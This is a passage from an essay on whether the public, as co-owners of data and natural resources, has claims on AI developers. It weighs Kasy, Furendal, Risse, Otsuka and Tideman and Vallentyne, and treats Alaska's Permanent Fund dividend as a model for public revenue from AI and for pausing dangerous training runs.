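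Free software has rules like these. The GNU General Public License lets anyone use and change a program, but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same licence. Williams explains that this prevents a company from making the community's work private. It is not settled whether the same rule applies to a model trained on the code. Programmers have sued over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, alleging that it reproduces their code in breach of the code's licences.

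A community could go further and release its future work only to people who agree not to train AI on it, or to do so only under certain safety conditions. A left-libertarian could accept this consent right because it would come from the contributors' agreement about their own work. But it would bind only people who had accepted the terms, unless copyright extended it to others, and the rest of humanity would have no share in it.

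The community could also withhold only its own material. By the formula above, if the people behind half of a developer's data refused to let him use it, the part of the error that depends on data would rise by about 21%. If those behind nine-tenths of it refused, that part would nearly double. The developer could still train a model, though a worse one. To prevent a dangerous training run, a group would need almost everyone to join and would have to deal with the copies he already had.

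### Control without ownership of the data

Kasy gives a different reason to think that individual rights over data will not protect people. Suppose a health insurer asks volunteers for their medical records and uses them to learn which publicly visible characteristics predict a disease. It can protect the volunteers with differential privacy, a technique that adds enough randomness to hide whether any particular person's record was in the data, so each volunteer can share her record safely. But the insurer can now refuse to cover everyone with the characteristics that predict the disease, including people who never shared anything.

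A woman who withheld her records therefore gains nothing, because the insurer learned the pattern from other people. Economists call this a data externality, and Kasy concludes that individual property rights in data are "toothless" against the harms of AI. Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* also criticises proposals to give people more control over their data, or more money for it, because much of data's benefit and harm comes from how it relates people to one another.

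Kasy proposes democratic control of what he calls the means of prediction: data, computing power, expertise and energy. Whoever controls these inputs decides what an AI system aims at. He wants the people affected by its decisions to share in that choice, for example through panels chosen by lot, like juries, or a system in which each person can vote or delegate her vote to someone else. He is more concerned with conflicts between people than with extinction, and he criticises both enthusiasts and "doomers" for treating AI as a conflict between humans and machines.

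This would give the public a real say, including over how developers use their computers, but it does not depend on the public owning the data. On Kasy's view, the woman the insurer turned away deserves a say even though she contributed nothing, while a volunteer the system never affects has a much weaker claim. A left-libertarian would also ask why being affected entitles people to control machines that somebody else owns. Self-ownership provides an answer when the machines threaten people's bodies, but losing an insurance policy is not a bodily injury. Kasy's argument therefore needs a democratic premise that self-ownership and shared ownership of natural resources do not supply.

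The same is true of the argument that Furendal finds most compelling for collective ownership of AI. He worries that a few companies could become so rich and powerful that they undermine democratic institutions. They can lobby against laws they dislike, and governments that depend on their investment may not dare to propose such laws. Taxing the companies and sharing out the money would leave much of this power intact, and regulation might fail because the companies could weaken it. Furendal thinks the public may therefore need to own part of the companies and help make their decisions.

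His argument from power would apply equally to a company that had commissioned all its training data and paid the writers generously, but not to a small firm that had copied the whole internet and built a harmless product with little influence. In the commons argument, the public already owns an input and has a claim on the company for that reason. The argument from power starts with the public owning nothing, and the public's need for control is a reason for it to acquire a share of the company.

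## Who may act for the owners, and what public funds control

If the public has a claim on AI developers, somebody has to press it. Left-libertarians mostly think the claim belongs to every person in the world, but international law gives each state control of the natural resources in its territory. A single government can therefore approve a data centre and keep the rent, even if most of the world's people would refuse permission.

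### Global owners and sovereign states

Tideman and Vallentyne (2001), in *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice*, conclude that shared ownership of natural resources has to be global. Sharing each country's land only among its own citizens would be egalitarian within that country, but people in countries with poor soil and no oil would get much less than others. They think that getting there first gives a country no more right to a larger share than it gives an individual. Each country, by which they mean its citizens, therefore owes a world fund, like Steiner's, the value of the unimproved natural resources it has claimed.

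On December 14, 1962, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on natural resources by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. Under the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 1803 (XVII)*, "peoples and nations" have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth. They may authorise, restrict or prohibit its development, but they must use their sovereignty for the well-being of "the people of the State concerned". The Assembly wanted to secure the economic independence of developing countries, and its resolution gives them the right to grant or refuse consent to foreign companies. It does not give people in other countries a share of the resources or a say in how they are used.

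Suppose that a country with 1% of the world's population allows a training run that will bring it 10 in rent and taxes. The run carries an expected loss of 100, spread evenly over everyone in the world. The country bears 1 of that loss and comes out ahead by 9, while the rest of the world loses 99. If 2 of the 10 is resource rent and the country pays it into a global fund, it gets back 0.02 as its share and still gains about 7. The rest of the world receives 1.98 against its expected loss of 99. Sharing rent globally would treat people elsewhere more fairly as owners, but it would do little to weaken the country's reason to approve the run.

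Other rules of international law require states to try to prevent serious harm to their neighbours. Those rules apply because of the harm, and would apply even if the neighbours owned nothing in common.

Each state can refuse a project only on its own territory, so a developer needs only one state to agree. If 20 countries could host a project and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is about 88%. If the whole world were jointly owned under a unanimity rule, a single refusal would block the project. A global majority vote would avoid both extremes, but no institution holds one. If each state had one vote, as in the General Assembly, Nauru's roughly 12,000 people would count for as much as India's 1.4 billion.

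One problem Tideman and Vallentyne list as unsolved is who should receive payments in places with no government, or with one too corrupt or inefficient to pass the money on. A global fund could try to pay people directly, but it would need a list of the world's inhabitants and some way to reach them.

### Risse's weaker common ownership

Mathias Risse agrees that humanity owns the earth, but he grants each co-owner much less than Steiner does. In *The Human Right to Water and Common Ownership of the Earth*, Risse (2013) starts from the premises that people need the earth's resources for everything they do, that nobody made those resources, and that it matters morally whether people can satisfy their basic needs. He thinks this supports an equal status for everyone, but neither equal shares nor a mutual veto. His model is the Boston Common when people grazed cattle there. Each co-owner could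 use the land within certain limits, but none had a claim to an equal portion or to the others' help in getting one.

A co-owner of the earth has three kinds of protection. She is free to use its resources. Others may not interfere when she uses them to meet her basic needs. She also has an immunity against political and economic arrangements that would deprive her of the opportunity to meet those needs.

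Risse uses this account to answer Murray Rothbard, who thought it absurd that a newborn in Pakistan might have a claim to a field a farmer had just cleared in Iowa. Risse's answer is that the child has a claim to an opportunity but not to that particular field. People in Slovenia or Chile likewise have no claim to another country's oil just because they have none at home. A country that hosts data centres could therefore keep all the rent, as long as the people it excluded could meet their basic needs somewhere.

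Water shows how little this might demand of developers. Risse cites the World Health Organization's minimum of 20 litres of clean water per person per day. The water that American data centres used directly in 2023 would have supplied that minimum to about 9 million people, but the data centres did not necessarily deprive anybody of drinking water. Risse notes that where people lack water, there is often enough of it, but it goes to other uses or nobody has built the infrastructure to deliver it. He also accepts markets in water, provided everyone can afford enough. A developer who bought water in a wet region would probably have done nothing wrong.

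Risse sets stricter requirements for those who hold power. He argues that because states are so much stronger than individuals, they must be bound to leave people able to meet their needs, rather than merely happen to do so. He derives individual liberties, fair trials and accountable government from this requirement, and applies the same duties to other powerful organisations.

The same reasoning could apply to a training run that might ruin most of the world's farmland. If the run does no damage, people keep their food and water only by luck, because nothing prevented the developer from taking them away. Risse was writing about water, not AI, but his argument supports binding limits on anyone with that much power over other people's survival. Steiner's equal share would give people more money, but it is a weaker basis for such limits.

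The limits would still fall well short of an owner's veto, since they would cover only threats to basic needs. The duty to impose them falls first on what Risse calls the "global order", the system of states together with institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. Nobody can speak for this order as a whole, so someone has to work out which state or institution must do what.

*On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014) raises a different difficulty. Before property law exists, the right to use the earth can sensibly be called a weak kind of ownership. But once a woman owns her house and yard under New Jersey law, it is unclear what humanity still owns there. Risse answers that property law remains legitimate only if everyone can still meet their basic needs. Someone who thought nobody had ever owned the earth could accept the same condition, so the word "ownership" seems to add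 little to it.

The essay also argues for a more specific account of basic needs, which Risse understands as physical health and the mental competence to choose and deliberate. By that standard, if AI systems took most people's jobs but a government kept everyone fed, housed and healthy, people might lose most of their income and influence and still have no complaint as co-owners of the earth.

### The coherence objection

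Risse had earlier argued, in *Does left-libertarianism have coherent foundations?* (2004), that Otsuka's version of left-libertarianism is incoherent. He thinks the reasons for sharing natural resources as Otsuka proposes are in deep tension with the reasons for accepting Otsuka's right of self-ownership, so anyone who holds one view should reject the other. In his opinion, left-libertarians can fix this only by taking on more commitments than most of them would want or by accepting a philosophically shallow theory.

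Such a tension could arise if a woman thinks her neighbour should share his fertile land because he did nothing to deserve it. He did nothing to deserve his strong arms either, so she may wonder why he can keep everything he earns with them. If she answers that he should be free to run his own life, he may ask why he then has to pay for the land he needs to live on.

Vallentyne and colleagues replied that self-ownership and shared resources are independent principles. They see little reason to demand that both rest on the same considerations, if that is what coherence means. Different rules may suit people and ore, because people direct their own lives and have full moral standing, while ore has no moral standing.

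This is a good answer to the complaint that the two principles have no common source, but it is less successful against the complaint that the reasons for one count against the other. The difference between a person and a piece of ore explains why nobody may cut off the neighbour's arms, but it does not by itself explain why undeserved luck matters in the distribution of land and not in the distribution of what strong arms can earn. Left-libertarians have to add that control over one's own powers is important enough to limit the pursuit of fairness. Vallentyne and colleagues think a full defence would weigh the abstract appeal of such principles against their implications in particular cases, and they do not attempt one in their reply. Steiner is less exposed to the objection because he derives both principles from equal freedom.

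Any attempt to use the public's claim against a developer faces a similar tension. If nature belongs to everyone, it seems reasonable for everyone to decide together how to use it, but it is hard to see who could have the authority to decide for people who each own themselves.

### Consent to a government

Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality*, bases political authority on each person's free consent and describes an ideal society as a confederation of voluntary associations. A review of the book, also titled *Libertarianism Without Inequality*, explains that he requires actual consent but allows it to be tacit, so someone who remains in her society as an adult has consented to its laws. Locke held a similar view, and the usual objection is that poor people cannot afford to leave. Otsuka's proviso would give everyone enough resources to make leaving a real choice. People who did not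 consent could also secede with a plot of land, even as a society of one, which he calls a "monity".

To test the idea, Otsuka imagines an archipelago with plenty of good islands and cheap travel between them. Bertram (2004), in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, reports that Otsuka would accept even a harsh theocracy there as legitimate, provided its members had joined freely. Bertram objects that the law lets people escape hopeless debts and bad marriages, so it should also let them escape a rash political choice. In the comments on Bertram's post, Otsuka replied that such protections are justified because people in the actual world are unequal. Among equals, he argued, informed adults could bind themselves permanently, although a more serious commitment would need a higher standard of consent. Tideman thinks nobody can permanently give up control over herself, so he would presumably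 side with Bertram.

Very few people have ever had a choice like the one in the archipelago. Most people have not received an equal share of the world's resources, and the police would stop them if they tried to secede with a plot of land. By Otsuka's standard, then, existing governments cannot treat residence as free consent. A left-libertarian who accepts this standard cannot simply let a government vote on her behalf about whether to allow a training run.

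Even perfect consent within one country would not solve the problem of risk to other countries. Otsuka's defence of binding agreements covers only those that "do not infringe the rights of third parties". The people of one island could agree to live beside a dangerous machine, but they could not accept the danger on behalf of people on the next island.

The lack of authority to act for the owners is a smaller obstacle to collecting payments than to refusing projects. An agent who collects rent can give each owner her share to spend as she likes, so he has few decisions to make for her. A refusal cannot be divided among the owners. If 60% of them want a training run and 40% do not, either decision overrides some of the owners. People who distrust the state therefore have a reason to prefer a payment claim, apart from Vallentyne's arguments for a liability rule.

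Otsuka accepts one authority that needs no consent, an "inter-political governing body" that would oversee the separate societies and enforce self-ownership and fair shares of resources. He accepts it because without it there would be disorder and chaos. The review objects that this is a substantial power for a theory that began by basing authority on consent. Still, it is the most plausible body in Otsuka's theory for stopping a dangerous run. Like a police force, it could stop a run that violated people's rights, but it would not have an owner's power to refuse a harmless run merely because most people disliked it.

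Another of Otsuka's views might restrict this body further. He thinks a person has no right to defend herself against an innocent attacker, such as a man who is violent because somebody spiked his drink. A developer who blamelessly believed that his system was safe might claim the same protection. But cutting off his electricity would harm him much less than the force people use to save themselves from a violent attacker, so Otsuka's view may not rule it out.

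### What the Alaska Permanent Fund pays

Alaska's dividend is the best-known payment to the public from natural resources. The state created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue, as El Cronista's *A major US state will deposit $1,200 into residents' bank accounts* (2026) explains. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income to go into the fund, which invests the money. These royalties are largely resource rent. The fund has helped pay residents a yearly dividend since 1982.

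Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026) reports that the fund was worth $91.9 billion after a return of 12.42%. The $3.8 billion was about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Much less went directly to residents. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) puts the expected total cost of that year's $1,000 payments at $685.3 million, about 18% of $3.8 billion. Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people began to receive $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs in October 2026.

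The scheme pays only Alaskans, whereas Steiner's would give everyone a share of the world's resources. To qualify, a person must live in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to stay. An Alaskan who moves to Chile loses her dividend, but under Steiner's scheme she would keep her share. If the whole world shared the $3.8 billion, each person would receive about 48 cents.

Alaskans also have no firm right to a particular amount. The dividend used to be set by a formula tied to the fund's market performance, but Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers abandoned it within the last decade because they considered it unaffordable. Politicians now set the amount in the state budget. For 2026 the governor proposed about $3,600 per person, which would have used about half of the state's savings, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). The legislature approved $1,000.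 If the payment were redress, as Steiner holds, a government would have no right to reduce it because money was short, just as a borrower has no right to reduce his debt for that reason.

The dividend does not give Alaskans a vote on how much oil companies may drill. An Alaskan who wants less drilling can vote for politicians who agree with her, whether or not she has ever applied for the money.

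### Money, votes and vetoes over AI companies

Vipra's data rent, like Alaska's dividend, would bring the public money but no shares, votes or board seats. A levy on computing power, charged for each hour a chip runs, could work the same way. Furendal's argument about corporate power also supports partial public ownership and a say in decisions.

Owning shares does not necessarily bring control, because a company can issue shares without votes. The main possibilities differ as follows:

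| Arrangement | Money for the public | Votes or board seats | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on data or computing | A charge for each unit used | None | None, unless the charge makes the run unprofitable |
| Non-voting shares | Dividends and gains in value | None | None |
| 10% of the voting shares | Dividends and gains in value | A tenth of the votes, and perhaps a board seat | Only if enough other shareholders agree |
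| Most of the voting shares | Dividends and gains in value | Usually control of the board | Yes |
| A "golden share" | None or very little | A veto over listed decisions | Yes, if the list includes training runs |

The golden share comes closest to a consent right, although it may bring in no money. It does not depend on the natural resources a company uses. A government could ask for one as a condition of a lease, buy one, or require one by law, even from a company that uses almost no land or ore.

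Any votes the public obtained would raise the problem of authority again, because a government or a fund manager would normally cast them. A manager whose job is to earn the highest return might vote for a training run that most citizens wanted to stop. The fund could instead give the shares to individual citizens and let them vote. But if 50 million citizens divided a 10% stake, each would have only one of every 500 million votes, and many would sell their shares, perhaps to investors who wanted faster development. Forbidding them to sell would keep the votes with citizens but take away the freedom that Steiner's lump sum is meant to give them.

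### Living on AI revenue

A public that receives money from AI companies has a financial reason not to restrain them. Suppose developers pay a country of 50 million people $50 billion a year, or $1,000 each, and a year's pause in training would stop that year's payments. A citizen who values her life at $10 million when she weighs small risks would give up the $1,000 to avoid a risk of death greater than 1 in 10,000. If she believed the year's training had a 1% chance of killing her, avoiding it would be worth $100,000 to her, and the dividend should make no difference. If she thought the risk was 1 in 100,000, avoiding it would be worth only $100, and she would oppose a pause she might have supported without the dividend. The dividend would therefore have the most influence where the danger seemed small or experts disagreed about it.

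The money might matter more if it paid for public services. The Juneau Empire reports that the Permanent Fund covers 50–60% of Alaska's state operations in an ordinary year. A government that relied on AI companies to that extent would have to cut services or raise other taxes during a pause. Politicians would also have their own reasons to keep the money coming. Since 2020, Alaska's lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. According to the Juneau Independent (2026), the extra $200 in 2026 came from oil prices that rose because of the Iran war, so residents can see directly that a more valuable resource brings a larger payment.

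None of this shows that the dividend has made Alaskans less willing to restrict drilling. The fund may even have made restrictions easier to afford. Oil now supplies only about a third of state revenue, because the state saved and invested some of its earlier income. A country could do the same with money from AI. Suppose it has 50 million citizens and a $100 billion fund, and a pause would reduce the value of AI shares by 20%. If the fund holds only AI shares, it loses $20 billion, or $400 per citizen. If it holds a tenth of its money in AI and its other investments keep their value, it loses $2 billion, or $40 per citizen.

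A public with no income from AI would have less to lose from a pause but might find one harder to impose, because the companies would keep the $50 billion and could spend some of it on lobbying. A levy might therefore leave the companies less money to fight a pause, but also make voters more reluctant to oppose the companies. It is hard to know in advance which effect would be larger.

The revenue would also widen the gap between the country that hosts the companies and everyone else. Its citizens would each receive $1,000 for accepting a risk that people elsewhere would bear without compensation. If a global fund shared the same $50 billion among eight billion people, each would receive $6.25 a year. Most of them would lose very little from a pause, but they could not vote in the country deciding on it.
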